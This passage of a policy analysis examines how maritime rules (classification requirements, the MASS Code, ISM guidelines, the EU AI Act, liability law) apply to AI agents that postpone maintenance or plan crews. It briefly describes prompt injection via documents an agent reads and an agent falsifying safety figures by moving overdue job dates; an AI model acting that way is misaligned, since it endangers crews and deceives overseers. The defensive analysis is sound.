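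The Act probably does not cover a Singapore company that hires Indian officers for a Panamanian-flagged ship, even if the ship regularly calls at Rotterdam. It is less clear whether the Act applies when a ship flies an EU flag but its manager is outside the EU. An officer in Manila might also be unable to enforce the right to an explanation, because the Act lists affected people among those it applies to only if they are in the EU. A Company with a mixed fleet would find it simpler and fairer to give all its seafarers the same notice and explanation.

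### What unions and managers want

The unions' main concern is how many people are on board. The ITF Seafarers' Trust, a charity founded by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), paid for both World Maritime University studies. Higginbottom argues in *An inconvenient truth on working hours* that together the studies make a formidable case for reviewing minimum manning. Coston (2024), writing for the Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime unions, says in *Further damning findings on seafarer fatigue* that the first study was controversial with the industry because it showed how much companies depended on excessive hours and false records.

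An agent that only schedules the same work more efficiently for the same crew does not answer that objection. In Bhatia and colleagues' survey, seafarers ranked realistic crew numbers first among long-term remedies, well above tamper-proof monitoring. Three-quarters wanted more people on board, about three more per ship on average, and 65.8% disagreed that new technology had reduced their workload. An agent that took over paperwork could help, but only if the company did not use the time saved to justify a smaller crew.

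The Company of Master Mariners of Australia found crewing practitioners open to AI for routine work. Shipowners put more weight than the unions do on how the rest rules work in practice. BIMCO, a large shipowners' association, says in *HTW 12* (2026) that the present fatigue rules are hard to apply consistently on board. It supports better rules but warns against unintended administrative burdens. Malta's flag administration told the Kairit investigators that managers remain responsible for crewing ships adequately, whatever the manning document requires.

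In February 2026 an IMO sub-committee began to examine whether the rules on work and rest, including how crews record their hours, are still adequate. It aims to finish in 2027, and any change to the treaties would take longer. Until any such change takes effect, an agent may lawfully plan a 91-hour work week under a flag state that sets minimum hours of rest rather than maximum hours of work.

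## What do classification societies ask of AI systems?

Classification societies approve a ship's steering gear and, on new ships, the software that controls it. They rarely check software that only keeps records. Most AI agents for maintenance and crewing handle records, so a society may never look at one, even if the agent can postpone work on machinery that the society surveys.

### How societies sort software

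IACS, the societies' international association, writes unified requirements that its members put into their own rules. Its requirement for software is *Computer-based systems* (2023), known as UR E22. It is mandatory for ships whose owners signed the building contract on or after 1 July 2024, and optional guidance for older ships. The Polish Register of Shipping's version, *Computer Based Systems* (2024), took effect on the same day.

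UR E22 covers software for control, alarm, monitoring, safety and internal communication, where class rules already apply to those functions. It leaves out ECDIS and other navigation equipment, which come under SOLAS. The category of a system depends on what could happen if it fails:

| Category | Effect of a failure | Examples | What the society checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No dangerous situation | Maintenance support, fuel monitoring, diagnostics | Normally nothing |
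| II | Could eventually lead to danger | Fuel treatment, machinery alarms | Design, test plans, tests and later changes |
| III | Could immediately lead to danger | Steering control, propulsion control, electric power | Design, test plans, tests and later changes |

For categories II and III, a surveyor attends one test at the factory, another on board, and a third with the ship's systems working together. The third test covers how one system responds when another fails, and a test like that might have exposed the mismatch between Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and its autopilot. An alarm must sound if a data link fails in a category II or III system, but none is required when a category I system loses its connection to the maintenance database.

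Once a ship is in service, its owner is responsible for managing software changes unless it appoints someone else. Someone must analyze the likely effects of a change before it is made. Tests must then show that the change works and has not broken anything else, and it must be possible to restore the previous version. The surveyor normally checks the records of these changes at the annual survey. The society requires no documents about changes to category I systems.

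The examples in the table are only guidance, because the category depends on the particular ship. A society can ask for a risk assessment before it accepts a category. It can also ask for information about a category I system to make sure that the system does not affect a more important one.

### Protection against attacks

IACS's *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), or UR E26, aims to protect ships from cyberattacks and has the same start date as UR E22. A companion requirement, UR E27, covers individual systems and equipment. IACS has completed a recommendation on cyber controls for older ships, according to NAFSGreen's *Class Top Stories*.

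UR E26 applies to systems that control or monitor physical processes, such as steering and power generation, and to their network connections with other systems, including the ship's administrative network. Any network outside its scope counts as "untrusted", which would include the company's office network. A responsible person on board must accept each remote connection to a protected system before it opens. The system must log each session, and the crew must be able to end it.

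These controls matter for AI agents because an attacker can hide instructions in a document or email that an agent reads, and an agent that follows them could misuse its access. UR E26 limits each human user to the privileges they need, and a Company would be wise to apply the same limit to an agent's account.

But UR E26's definition of a cyber incident excludes system failures, so these rules do not apply if an agent postpones the wrong overhaul with no attacker involved.

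### Bureau Veritas on machine learning

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025) is a guidance note, so its recommendations are not binding. It covers software that learns patterns from data, such as a model that predicts engine failures from sensor readings. It does not cover language models or the integration of machine learning into larger systems, and AI agents fall outside it for both reasons. It still gives an idea of the evidence a classification society might ask for.

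The guidance separates the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which adapts and operates it. The deployer has to validate the system under real conditions. A shipping company that sets up a supplier's agent would therefore have to do much of the work itself, and few companies have people who can.

The documentation starts with the system's tasks, its limits and the ways people might misuse it. It also describes what happens when conditions get worse. In a degraded state, such as after losing one sensor, the system can continue with reduced performance. In a more serious failure, it should fall back to a safe condition, such as manual operation.

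The risk classes, which come from the EU AI Act, are minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. Limited-risk systems include chatbots and recommendation systems, while high-risk systems significantly affect safety, fundamental rights or critical operations. A maintenance tool that only makes recommendations could seem limited-risk, but the same tool might be high-risk if it could change the maintenance schedule for steering gear.

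**Human oversight.** NI692 has five degrees of automation, which roughly match the levels of authority used for AI agents:

| Degree | What the system does | Nearest level of authority |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Takes no action | None |
| A1 | Gives analyses, forecasts or recommendations | Advise |
| A2 | Carries out decisions that a person has explicitly approved | Act after a person approves |
| A3 | Acts without approval but always informs the operator | Act alone |
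| A4 | Acts without approval and informs the operator only in an emergency | Act alone |

The difference between A3 and A4 matters for maintenance because an engineer who is told about every postponement can still object. A separate scale describes oversight, from H1, where a person takes part in every decision, to H4, where a person steps in only after an incident.

The labels are hard to apply consistently. In one of the guidance's examples, a tool predicts maintenance needs, and a person verifies its recommendations and adjusts the schedule. Bureau Veritas labels this A0 and H4, but A1 would fit its own definitions better because the person checks the tool's recommendations before anyone acts on them.

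Operators should be able to stop or override the system at any time. To prevent overconfidence, the guidance recommends that people cross-check critical outputs and that the deployer monitor how much operators rely on the system. These measures go beyond training, which experiments suggest is not enough on its own.

**Data.** The company and its supplier should document where the data came from, when it was collected and what biases it may have. Training data should represent real operating conditions as far as possible. It must not overlap with the test data, or the system might do well in the test only because it has already seen the answers.

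Estimates can fill some gaps in data, such as a few missing temperature readings. But a missing test date for a standby pump is itself a warning, and an estimate would hide it.

**Training and testing.** The provider should explain its choice of model, describe how it trained the model, and report its performance with a reason for each measure. In one example, a vessel-detection model has to be at least 90% accurate. That would be a poor test for a maintenance tool. Take the earlier example of 1,000 items, of which 20 were faulty:

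| | Faults found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that flags 90% of faulty items and 5% of sound ones | 18 of 20 | 49 | 94.9% | 0.41 |
| Tool that never flags anything | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 |

The useless tool scores higher on accuracy because almost everything is sound. F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed faults, ranks the tools correctly. NI692 lists F1 as a suitable measure for anomaly detection, so an applicant who follows the guidance closely would avoid ranking the tools by accuracy.

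**Robustness.** The provider should also test the system on disturbed inputs and on inputs unlike its training data. For a maintenance tool, these might be records with misspelled component names, or records for a pump whose maker is not in the training data. The applicant proposes the pass marks, but Bureau Veritas can reject them. It says, for example, that a maximum error rate of 0.3 may not be good enough.

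**Monitoring and changes.** After installation, the deployer should monitor the input data, the accuracy of the results and how operators use the system. If data stops arriving or the results fall below the agreed limits, safeguards should respond automatically, for example by suspending the system's actions. Logs should be kept long enough for an investigation after an incident. A change that affects the system's documented purpose or operating conditions requires new approval from the society. Smaller updates do not automatically require it, but the deployer should document and test them.

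### Rules, notations and advice from other societies

Other societies' documents on AI and autonomy are mostly optional. Many of them lead to a notation, an entry in the class record showing that the ship meets extra requirements its owner has chosen.

DNV's notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions, according to DNV's *AROS class notation*. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* explains that they took effect on 1 January 2025 and also cover the remote operating center ashore. DNV's recommended practice for AI, DNV-RP-0671, describes how to build a case that a system is trustworthy throughout its life.

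ABS offers optional notations for smart functions, such as machinery health monitoring, and for autonomous and remote-control functions. ABS's *Technology Trends 2026* calls agentic AI the most consequential development in the field, but it is an outlook and contains no requirements. Ship Management International reports that ClassNK, the Japanese society, has given the container ship Genbu a notation for autonomous ships. Lloyd's Register and the Korean Register publish procedures and guidance for digital or autonomous ships.

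| Status | Documents | Who has to follow them |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | UR E22, E26 and E27, through each society's own rules | Owners of new ships within their scope |
| Optional notations | DNV's AROS, ABS's smart and autonomous notations, ClassNK's notation for autonomous ships | Owners who choose the notation |
| Advice | NI692, DNV-RP-0671 | Nobody, unless a contract or approval refers to them |

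None of the binding rules is specific to AI. IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)* describes the lack of specific hardware and software requirements as the main barrier to autonomous ships, because without them nobody can clearly define what to verify. The same problem arises with AI agents.

### An agent that can postpone work on steering gear

Large ships typically have hydraulic steering gear with two electric pumps, either of which can move the rudder. Suppose one pump is due for an overhaul, and an AI agent is allowed to postpone the work by up to 30 days without asking anyone.

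Under UR E22, the owner would probably put the agent in category I, because it is a maintenance support system. It does not move the rudder, and if it stops working, the ship steers as before. But an agent can also fail by making a bad decision, such as postponing work on a worn pump. The pump may then break down weeks later, and if the other pump fails too, the ship cannot steer. This fits the definition of category II, where a failure "could eventually lead to dangerous situations". A careful society would ask for a risk assessment. The limits on the agent's authority would matter a great deal, since an agent that only advises leaves the decision with an engineer.

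In category I, the society might ask only for a description of the agent. In category II, it would want to approve the design and test plans and attend the tests. The owner would also have to record every software change.

NI692 excludes the agent, but if a society applied the same approach anyway, the owner would have to answer questions like these:

| Topic | What the society would want to know |
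|---|---|
| Limits | Which pumps the agent may deal with, how long it may delay work, and what it does if the other pump also has work overdue |
| Missing data | Whether the overhaul keeps its original date if a sensor or the ship's link fails |
| Oversight | Who hears about each postponement, and how they can reverse it |
| Data | Whether the records match what engineers found when they opened similar pumps |
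| Testing | How many worn pumps the agent missed, and how it handled unfamiliar makes and altered records |
| Monitoring | What engineers find at each postponed overhaul |
| Changes | Whether the owner will seek a new approval before extending the agent to other equipment |

The monitoring question is the most valuable because every postponed overhaul eventually shows whether the agent was right. A society with many clients could collect these results across several fleets and learn more than any one owner could.

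### If the agent runs on an office server

In practice, the society might not ask any of these questions. UR E22 deals with systems that a builder or owner installs on a ship, so an agent in the office that changes dates in a shared database is unlikely to come up. If the ship's building contract dates from before July 2024, the current version of UR E22 is only guidance.

UR E26 could apply if the agent collects running hours or pressure readings directly from the steering gear's computer on a new ship. That connection would need protection, and someone on board would have to accept any remote access. These rules would protect the computer from intruders, but they would not test whether the agent's decisions were sound. If a crew member types the running hours into the PMS and the steering gear has no connection to it, these protections would not apply either.

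A society is more likely to come across the agent through the PMS itself. Some owners have schemes that let the society rely on maintenance records for its surveys. DNV (2025) has grouped several of these schemes under the label PMS.A. A surveyor auditing the records could ask why the overhaul moved and who decided to move it. But the surveyor would need to know that an agent might be involved, and the record may not show that.

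A supplier could also volunteer for a review called an Approval in Principle, which Bureau Veritas offers for maritime software, according to its *Maritime Machine Learning Systems*. The review looks at how the software works, what data it uses and where bias could arise.

Under the present arrangement, an agent on one ship's computer is more likely to attract a surveyor's attention than an agent in the office that can postpone the same job across 50 ships. Societies could fix this by basing their checks on what the software can change, wherever it runs.

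### The argument for independent assurance

In *Why AI in maritime safety requires class discipline* (Cyprus Shipping News, 2026), Anil Kumar Korupoju, a senior surveyor at the Indian Register of Shipping, argues that AI that affects safety needs the same independent scrutiny as a ship's structure, propulsion or fire protection. One of his main reasons is that AI often gets worse gradually, as sensors drift or a ship moves to different waters, so crews may keep relying on it after it has become unreliable.

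He wants a record of what each system is for, what data it uses and how it can fail. He also wants tests on real routes and in real seasons. His society requires owners to be able to restore an earlier approved version of a system. The society reassesses a system after a significant update, a change in operating conditions or a marked drop in performance.

Korupoju focuses mainly on collision warnings and structural monitoring, and he lists condition-based maintenance among the clearly defined uses where AI already brings benefits. But his argument also applies to an agent that can postpone work on steering gear, since the agent's mistakes may stay hidden until the pump fails.

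He also works for a society that sells such approvals, and the record of class approval is mixed. Neither the shipyard nor the society noticed that Viking Sky's oil tanks were too shallow, and a class survey of Ovit two months before its grounding found no problems with the equipment. Still, a society has engineers, regular access to ships and experience with many owners, while the supplier has a stake in the sale and most shipowners lack the expertise to test the software.

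### When the software changes after approval

A conventional DNV certificate usually lasts three to five years, but DNV warned in a 2023 announcement that each new data point could invalidate an AI system's certificate (*DNV launches new recommended practices for industrial AI*, Hydrocarbon Engineering). This is true of systems that keep learning while in use. The language models behind most agents do not learn from each task, but an agent still changes whenever the supplier replaces the model or the company edits the agent's instructions or connects a new database.

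In March 2026, IACS sent IMO comments on the certificates for autonomous ships. Its *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) suggested recording the certified software version and stating, by version number, when a new survey or verification is necessary. An owner could then install minor fixes without calling a surveyor each time, and an inspector could see at once whether the software on board was still the certified version.

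The proposal covers only ships under the MASS Code, IMO's code for autonomous ships, and their remote operations centers. For an AI agent, the record would have to identify the model, its instructions, the functions it can call and its permissions, not just one version number. A company could turn an agent that drafts into one that acts alone by changing a single permission, without updating the software.

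A Company may also be unable to return to an earlier version if the model runs on a supplier's servers and the supplier has withdrawn that version. A Company that wants its agent approved should therefore negotiate how long each version will remain available and how much notice it will get of changes. DNV (2026) argues that a one-time check is insufficient for AI and that assurance must continue for as long as the system is in use. A yearly survey is too infrequent for this, and somebody would have to pay for the continuing assurance.

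### Societies that sell AI tools

Some societies now develop AI products as well as judging those of other companies. DNV offers its customers RuleAgent, while ABS uses AI in its own classification work. A society gains useful experience from building these tools, but it may be reluctant to publish strict tests that its own product would fail, or to approve a competitor's product.

NI692 recommends that providers and deployers document their conflicts of interest. For example, if the company that supplied the data also helps evaluate the model, an independent team should review the data. Societies could apply the same principle to themselves by having another society review any AI tool they sell to shipowners.

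Classification societies also have an older conflict of interest, because shipowners pay them and can move their ships to another society. A society that demands much more evidence about AI than its competitors could lose customers. Common IACS requirements would reduce that pressure because all members would have to apply them.

An owner who relies on a classification society's AI tool may not be able to hold the society to the tool's answers. The terms for DNV's *AI Assistant*, a separate chatbot on its website, state that the chatbot cannot provide authoritative or professional advice. If an agent postponed an overhaul because a summary of the rules left out an exception, a surveyor would presumably still apply the full rule.

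### Testing a system that accepts any text

Steering control software receives a limited range of signals, such as rudder orders between two fixed angles. Engineers can test the extremes, a good sample of values in between and the loss of each signal. An AI agent that reads maintenance notes can receive any sentence an engineer might write, in any language, with any combination of records. Engineers cannot test all of these inputs, which may be one reason Bureau Veritas left language models out of its guidance.

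Testing a sample still helps, but it takes many cases to rule out rare mistakes. If an agent wrongly postpones critical jobs with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no mistake in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without a mistake, because the chance of seeing none at *p* = 0.001 is then about 5%. Software can run the cases quickly, but an engineer has to establish the right answer to each, and the cases have to resemble those the agent will meet at sea. The tester has to run them again after a model update.

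Limits on what the agent can do are easier to test. Suppose ordinary software between the agent and the PMS allows steering gear work to be postponed only if three conditions hold: the delay is no more than 14 days, the other pump passed a test in the past month, and no other steering gear job is overdue. Each condition is either true or false, so there are eight combinations, and only one should allow the postponement. A surveyor could watch all eight tests in a few minutes, whatever model the agent uses.

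These limits would not make the agent's judgment any better, and they depend on the records being true.

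## What do international and European rules require?

No binding class rule or international treaty requires fixed limits between an AI agent and the PMS, though an owner could set them and a surveyor could test them in minutes. The ISM Code doesn't mention AI, but it holds the Company responsible for its ships' maintenance whether an engineer or software plans it. The newer rules on AI and autonomous software deal mainly with self-steering ships, navigation equipment and decisions about workers, so they mostly don't cover an agent that postpones overhauls.

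### What the MASS Code means by an agent

The most detailed international rules on software that takes over a crew's work are in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary, so each flag state decides whether to use it. A binding version should enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to *MSC 111 Brief* (2026), a summary of the May session. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) notes that several delegations thought that date unrealistic and suggested 2036.

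The MASS Code defines an agent as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions". A control action can be acquiring information, analyzing it, making a decision or carrying it out. Every step of the fuel pump decision is a control action. An agent that looks up the standby pump's last test acquires information, and one that moves the due date carries out a decision. The chief engineer is also an agent under this definition. For each way of operating the ship, the owner should describe which functions are autonomous, which agents perform them, where those agents are and who or what supervises them.

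"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning, covering processes and equipment designed and verified to determine control actions under specified conditions without human intervention. This excludes an agent that waits for the superintendent's approval. Taken literally, the definition also excludes an agent that acts alone but has not been verified, even though that kind of agent most needs rules.

### Does it apply to a ship with a full crew?

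Suppose the cargo ship with two fuel pumps has its normal crew, and the office lets an agent postpone overhauls without asking anyone. The MASS Code arguably applies. Under its preamble, a MASS differs from a conventional ship because it uses autonomous or remotely operated technology to augment or replace functions the crew would otherwise perform. Here, software replaces the chief engineer's judgment on whether an overhaul can wait. The Code's provisions are also meant to cover ships where a single function is autonomous and people handle everything else.

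The stronger argument is that the MASS Code does not cover software that plans maintenance or selects crew. Chapter 2 limits the Code to cargo ships with systems that enable autonomous or remote operations, and only where the flag administration considers the other rules impracticable or insufficient. A ship with nobody on the bridge cannot follow rules written for an officer on watch, so it needs different ones, but a ship that uses software to plan overhauls can still inspect its machinery at appropriate intervals, as the ISM Code requires. Under the preamble, enhanced automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. The chapters on specific functions cover navigation, fire protection, cargo, anchoring and machinery, among other things, but not maintenance planning or crew selection.

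Read literally, the definitions would also be far too broad. They would make almost every modern ship a MASS, because an autopilot determines rudder movements without human intervention and superintendents have postponed overhauls from ashore for decades.

A crewing agent is even further from the MASS Code's scope, because it mostly replaces work done in the office. The Code does not cover passenger ships. It could most clearly apply to an agent on a ship that already counts as a MASS. Chapter 10 covers software that supports autonomous functions, which could include an agent that schedules maintenance on the ship's autonomous navigation system.

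In May, the Committee considered a paper from the Republic of Korea on AI that helps seafarers, remote operators and inspectors with maintenance decisions. It put the paper among the documents for an "experience-building phase", in which states will collect evidence for the binding version. The working group ran out of time to design that phase, so it is too early to know whether evidence from crewed ships will count.

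### What a Company could borrow from it

A Company can apply the MASS Code's provisions to its agents voluntarily. Most of them need some adapting:

| Subject | What the MASS Code recommends | What it could mean for a maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (8.7) | People can interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it, with ample time to take over | An engineer hears of each postponement while the original date is still achievable |
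| Record-keeping (9.10) | Logs allow a complete reconstruction, including automated decisions, and last at least 30 days | Logs last until someone has opened the pump and recorded its condition |
| Software (chapter 10) | Software has defined limits, is explainable and auditable, and can be traced to those who develop, deploy or operate it | The SMS lists the equipment the agent may deal with and who answers for it |
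| Safety management (chapter 11) | Procedures cover the system's capabilities, limitations and fallback actions, and internal checks show that they work | The crew knows how to plan maintenance if the agent stops |
| Manning (chapter 14) | Everyone's role is clear, there are enough people to avoid fatigue, and one human master is responsible at any time | Engineers have time to check the agent's proposals |
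| Maintenance (chapter 15) | People can isolate autonomous systems before working on them and restart them safely afterwards | Someone can stop the agent, correct its data and restart it without losing jobs |

Chapter 15, in the last row, covers the maintenance of autonomous systems. It does not address using such systems to plan the maintenance of other machinery. It recommends that qualified people, on board or ashore, verify the cause of any fault and correct it.

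The 30-day minimum for logs would be much too short for maintenance. If an agent postpones an overhaul in March and the pump fails in May, the record of its reasoning could already be gone. The logs should also be available on request to the flag administration and accident investigators, which would help them reconstruct what an agent did.

Under the MASS Code's oversight provisions, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. But the Code gives no measure of being prepared, such as how many approvals one person can handle in a morning or how often they should practice the work themselves. Manawanui's officers were able to take the ship out of autopilot but did not realize they needed to.

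Under the strictest provision on planning, an autonomous navigation system should be unable to use a voyage plan, or any change to one, until the master has verified and approved it. A similar restriction on Muros would at least have ensured that the master saw the new route before the ship followed it. An office agent that sends revised plans to a crewed ship is not required to have this restriction, although the master remains responsible for the voyage.

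### Europe's proposal for AI on the bridge

EU countries have argued that IMO should write standards specifically for AI. A draft of their case, the European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), proposes performance standards for AI embedded in navigation and communication equipment. The standards would cover functions such as classifying objects on radar, warning of groundings on ECDIS and sorting distress alerts.

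According to the draft, neither SOLAS nor the ISM Code provides a systematic way to evaluate AI's particular weaknesses, and the MASS framework will not either. Its example is a system that performs reliably in familiar conditions but fails when a sensor is degraded or when it encounters an unusual type of ship that was missing from its training data. Without a common test, equipment certifiers must either reject such a system or approve it by their own criteria, and the shipowner cannot be sure that it complies with SOLAS.

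The claim is convincing for equipment approval. IMO's standard for ECDIS lists the alarms the system must have, but it was not written for assessing a model that learned from data. The claim is only partly right for the ISM Code, which already covers the risks of AI because it requires a Company to assess all identified risks to its ships, people and the environment and to establish safeguards. However, a Company lacks a method for measuring the risks of AI.

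The proposed standards would address risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness, human oversight, and traceable records, much like the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They would apply only where a failure could endanger people, property or the environment. The Commission expects little extra cost for shipowners, because manufacturers would have to demonstrate compliance when seeking approval.

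Agents for maintenance and crewing would not benefit, because the draft covers only bridge and radio equipment required by SOLAS. It also describes many administrative, monitoring and optimization uses of AI as posing little or no risk. That is true of matching invoices, but less true of changing maintenance records. On Viking Sky, the evidence that the oil was too low was in routine measurements and a drawing. Software that handled them badly could have contributed to the blackout without involving any bridge equipment.

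The Maritime Safety Committee considered a paper from Austria and other states on the subject in May. One view was that it would be premature to propose a new work item at the next meeting. Another was that the scope should be widened to cover the whole chain, including technology companies ashore. The Committee noted the paper and invited interested states to work with its sponsors on a proposal to a future session for a non-mandatory instrument on AI in safety-critical equipment. So there is no work item yet, and the draft's plan to finish in 2028 looks optimistic. The wider scope would bring the work closer to covering office agents, although the term "safety-critical equipment" could still exclude databases.

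At the same session, the Committee approved software maintenance guidelines for computer-based navigation and communication equipment. The guidelines therefore do not cover a PMS or an AI agent that plans overhauls. The Committee also agreed to help write a non-mandatory maritime cyber code, due in 2028.

The Committee's next session is provisionally set for 14 to 18 December 2026. Its working group on autonomous ships should then design the experience-building phase and a template for reporting results. A flag state that wants IMO to receive evidence about maintenance agents could ask for the template to include it.

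### How the AI Act treats marine equipment

The EU's AI Act affects ships in two main ways. Its employment rules are likely to cover an agent that ranks officers for jobs. It also affects ships through the Marine Equipment Directive, a 2014 law that requires equipment such as radar and ECDIS on EU-flagged ships to meet common design and testing standards.

The Act mostly affects AI in this equipment indirectly. The European Commission must take the Act's safety requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards under the Directive. Once the Commission had written those requirements into the standards, manufacturers would meet them through ordinary equipment approval. The Commission argues that, because any IMO standard could affect both EU laws, the subject falls under the EU's exclusive competence, meaning that member states have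 to act jointly.

A maintenance agent in the office probably falls outside both routes. SOLAS does not require ships to carry an approved PMS, and planning an overhaul is not a decision about a worker unless the agent also assigns the job based on an engineer's behavior. The same Company could therefore have to explain to an officer how its AI ranked them, while the AI Act would not require it to explain to anyone why its AI postponed work on the steering gear.

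### The ISM guidelines are changing

For ordinary ships, the revision of the ISM guidelines could matter more than any of the rules on AI. In July 2026 an IMO sub-committee began revising both sets of guidelines, one for flag administrations and one for companies. ABS reports that a group will prepare draft amendments for the summer of 2027 and the work should finish in 2028. The NTSB's investigation of the Dali strengthened the case for the revision.

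Guidelines have some legal weight, although they do not bind companies as the ISM Code does. Section 1.2.3 of the Code requires an SMS to ensure that the Company takes "applicable codes, guidelines and standards" into account, including those that IMO recommends. An auditor can therefore ask why a Company has departed from them.

**Management of change** is a set procedure for finding and reducing the risks of a change before making it. The new guidelines may ask companies to follow this procedure before any significant operational, organizational or technological change. Introducing an agent that can postpone overhauls should clearly qualify. It is less clear whether "significant" would include changing one permission so that the agent no longer waits for approval, or a supplier replacing the underlying model.

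**Digital safety management systems.** Flag administrations may have to recognize a safety management system (SMS) that exists only in digital form, and IMO has received a proposal for definitions, construction standards and audit guidance for such systems. A digital SMS would be easy to connect to an AI agent, which could answer a crew member's question about a procedure or draft a revision after an accident. The agent would not be allowed to publish the revision by itself, because section 11 of the ISM Code already requires authorized personnel to review and approve changes to SMS documents.

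ABS also expects auditors to challenge procedures that exist only to satisfy outsiders. Language models make such procedures easy to write, so challenging them could become a larger part of an auditor's job.

Companies may have to judge their safety management systems by objective safety indicators as well as by compliance checklists. Indicators could reveal a decline that an annual audit misses, but an agent that maintains the records can also make the figures look better, for example by moving the dates of overdue jobs. Engineers' findings at postponed overhauls would be harder to distort than the number of overdue jobs or near-miss reports.

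The revision may also make the DPA more accountable for safety culture and adequate resources, and allow some flexibility in the interval between internal audits. Longer intervals would suit ships with difficult schedules but would give an agent's mistakes more time to accumulate.

ABS's list of themes does not mention AI, but the guidelines could cover agents through these general provisions. IMO's sub-committee on training and watchkeeping will address fatigue and crewing in parallel.

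### Who answers when an agent errs?

Suppose an AI agent postpones a ship's fuel pump overhaul until after the next port call without asking anyone. Both pumps then fail in a strait, and the ship runs aground. An engineer is injured, and seawater ruins some of the cargo.

The Company is responsible to the flag state for its duties under the ISM Code, and using software does not transfer them to the supplier. The administration could find that nobody had defined who held authority over the agent, and could ultimately withdraw the Company's Document of Compliance.

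The cargo claim would depend on when the agent made its mistake. Under the Hague-Visby Rules, which govern many contracts for carrying goods by sea, the carrier must use due diligence to make the ship seaworthy before and at the beginning of the voyage. In the *Muncaster Castle* case in 1961, Britain's highest court decided that a carrier cannot escape this duty by hiring a reputable contractor. A repairer's fitter had failed to secure some valve covers properly, water damaged the cargo, and the carrier had to pay. A court could well hold a carrier responsible for a software supplier's carelessness in the same way.

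If the agent moved the date during the voyage, the answer is less certain. The Rules excuse the carrier for the neglect of the master, crew or its other "servants" in managing the ship, so a carrier might escape liability if a superintendent wrongly postponed the job. Software is not obviously anyone's servant, and a court would have to decide whether to attribute the mistake to the person who set the agent up. If it did not, the carrier could lose this defense by replacing the superintendent with an agent.

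The injured engineer would normally claim from the shipowner first. In the EU, they may also have a claim against the software's manufacturer under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive does not compensate a shipowner for damage to the ship, so the Company depends on its contract with the software supplier for that, and suppliers commonly cap their liability.

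The master is in the most awkward position. Under the MASS Code, a human master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times and should have the means to intervene. The master of an ordinary ship also has overriding authority, but may not have been told that an agent in the office moved the date. A court or investigator is unlikely to blame a master for a decision that nobody reported to them, though the master may still have to explain why the ship entered a narrow strait with a doubtful pump. If the Company sends the master a daily list of 50 changes, it can later point out that the master was informed, even if the important change was easy to miss.

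When a superintendent approves an agent's proposal, the log records their name, so they are the obvious person to blame after an accident. But the Company is still responsible for how many proposals it asked one person to judge.

Several questions remain open even for autonomous ships. In May, one state wanted the MASS Code's preamble to emphasize liability, including possible strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the more autonomous ships, but the adopted preamble does not mention liability. IMO reports that the Committee saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks and duties. The accountability principle in chapter 10 would make software traceable to the entities that develop, deploy or operate it, but it does not divide the cost of an accident among them.

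If a charterer runs the agent, the Company could require in the charter party that the agent address only named people on board, identify itself in each message, and keep its logs.

### General duties or rules for AI?

Those who prefer existing duties can point out that a Company must already control the risks of an AI agent, whatever model the agent uses and however much authority it has. A dedicated standard would take years, and the agents it described might be obsolete by then. IMO built the MASS Code on similar reasoning. The Code sets goals where it can, aims to be technology neutral, and lists avoiding unintended regulatory barriers as an objective. Some delegations repeated that last point in May.

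The history of ECDIS supports this view up to a point. Under its detailed standard, manufacturers built models that met every requirement and still gave officers more warnings than they could read. A detailed standard for AI agents could similarly lead suppliers to build a convincing approval screen that nobody reads.

The European Commission's strongest argument for specific rules is that a general duty gives nobody a test to apply. If two companies each write that they have "assessed the risks" of the same agent, but only one tested it on 3,000 cases, an auditor has no basis for preferring that company. Some delegations in May noted that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee autonomous ships. Flag states without that expertise might find it easier to check an agent against a list of requirements than to judge a Company's reasoning.

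Specific rules make most sense for products that are the same on every ship, such as an AI function in a radar, because one laboratory can test them for everyone. The risk from a maintenance agent depends much more on the permissions and records that each Company gives it, so testing at the supplier's office cannot settle whether it is safe. General duties suit that case better, but they need an auditor who knows what to ask. For example, the auditor on Kaami had ECDIS on the list but did not check the safety contour. The revised ISM guidelines would give auditors a starting point if they named AI agents as an example of a change that needs a risk assessment and listed the permissions, logs and stop function to check.

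## What oversight would be adequate?

A workable test for auditors of an AI agent's oversight is whether somebody has the information, time, authority and record they need to catch an error before it does harm. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the legal scholar Gustavo da Luz reads four similar conditions into IMO's code for autonomous ships and warns of a "capability gap", where a person holds responsibility without the means to carry it out. The warning concerns masters who command ships from ashore, but a superintendent who has to approve forty proposals in a morning can be in the same position.

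The test works out differently for each of the three tasks:

| | Postponing a pump overhaul | Sorting near-miss reports | Planning crews and rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Superintendent | DPA | Crewing manager |
| Information | The standby pump's last test, from the original record, and what the engineer has noticed | The reporter's own words | The hours officers first entered, and the candidates the agent ranked low |
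| Time | Before the original due date | The same day, for a serious report | Before the next watch, or before the contract ends |
| Authority | To refuse, and to restore the old date | To reopen any report | To send another officer or hold the ship in port |
| Record | Old date, new date, reason and approver | The original text beside the agent's version | Each ranking and each changed entry |

Oversight of maintenance usually falls short for lack of information, because what the engineer noticed may not be in any database, while oversight of crewing more often falls short for lack of authority. A crewing manager may see that an officer is exhausted but have no budget for a replacement and no power to delay the ship, and a better display would not change that.

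### Sorting actions by consequence

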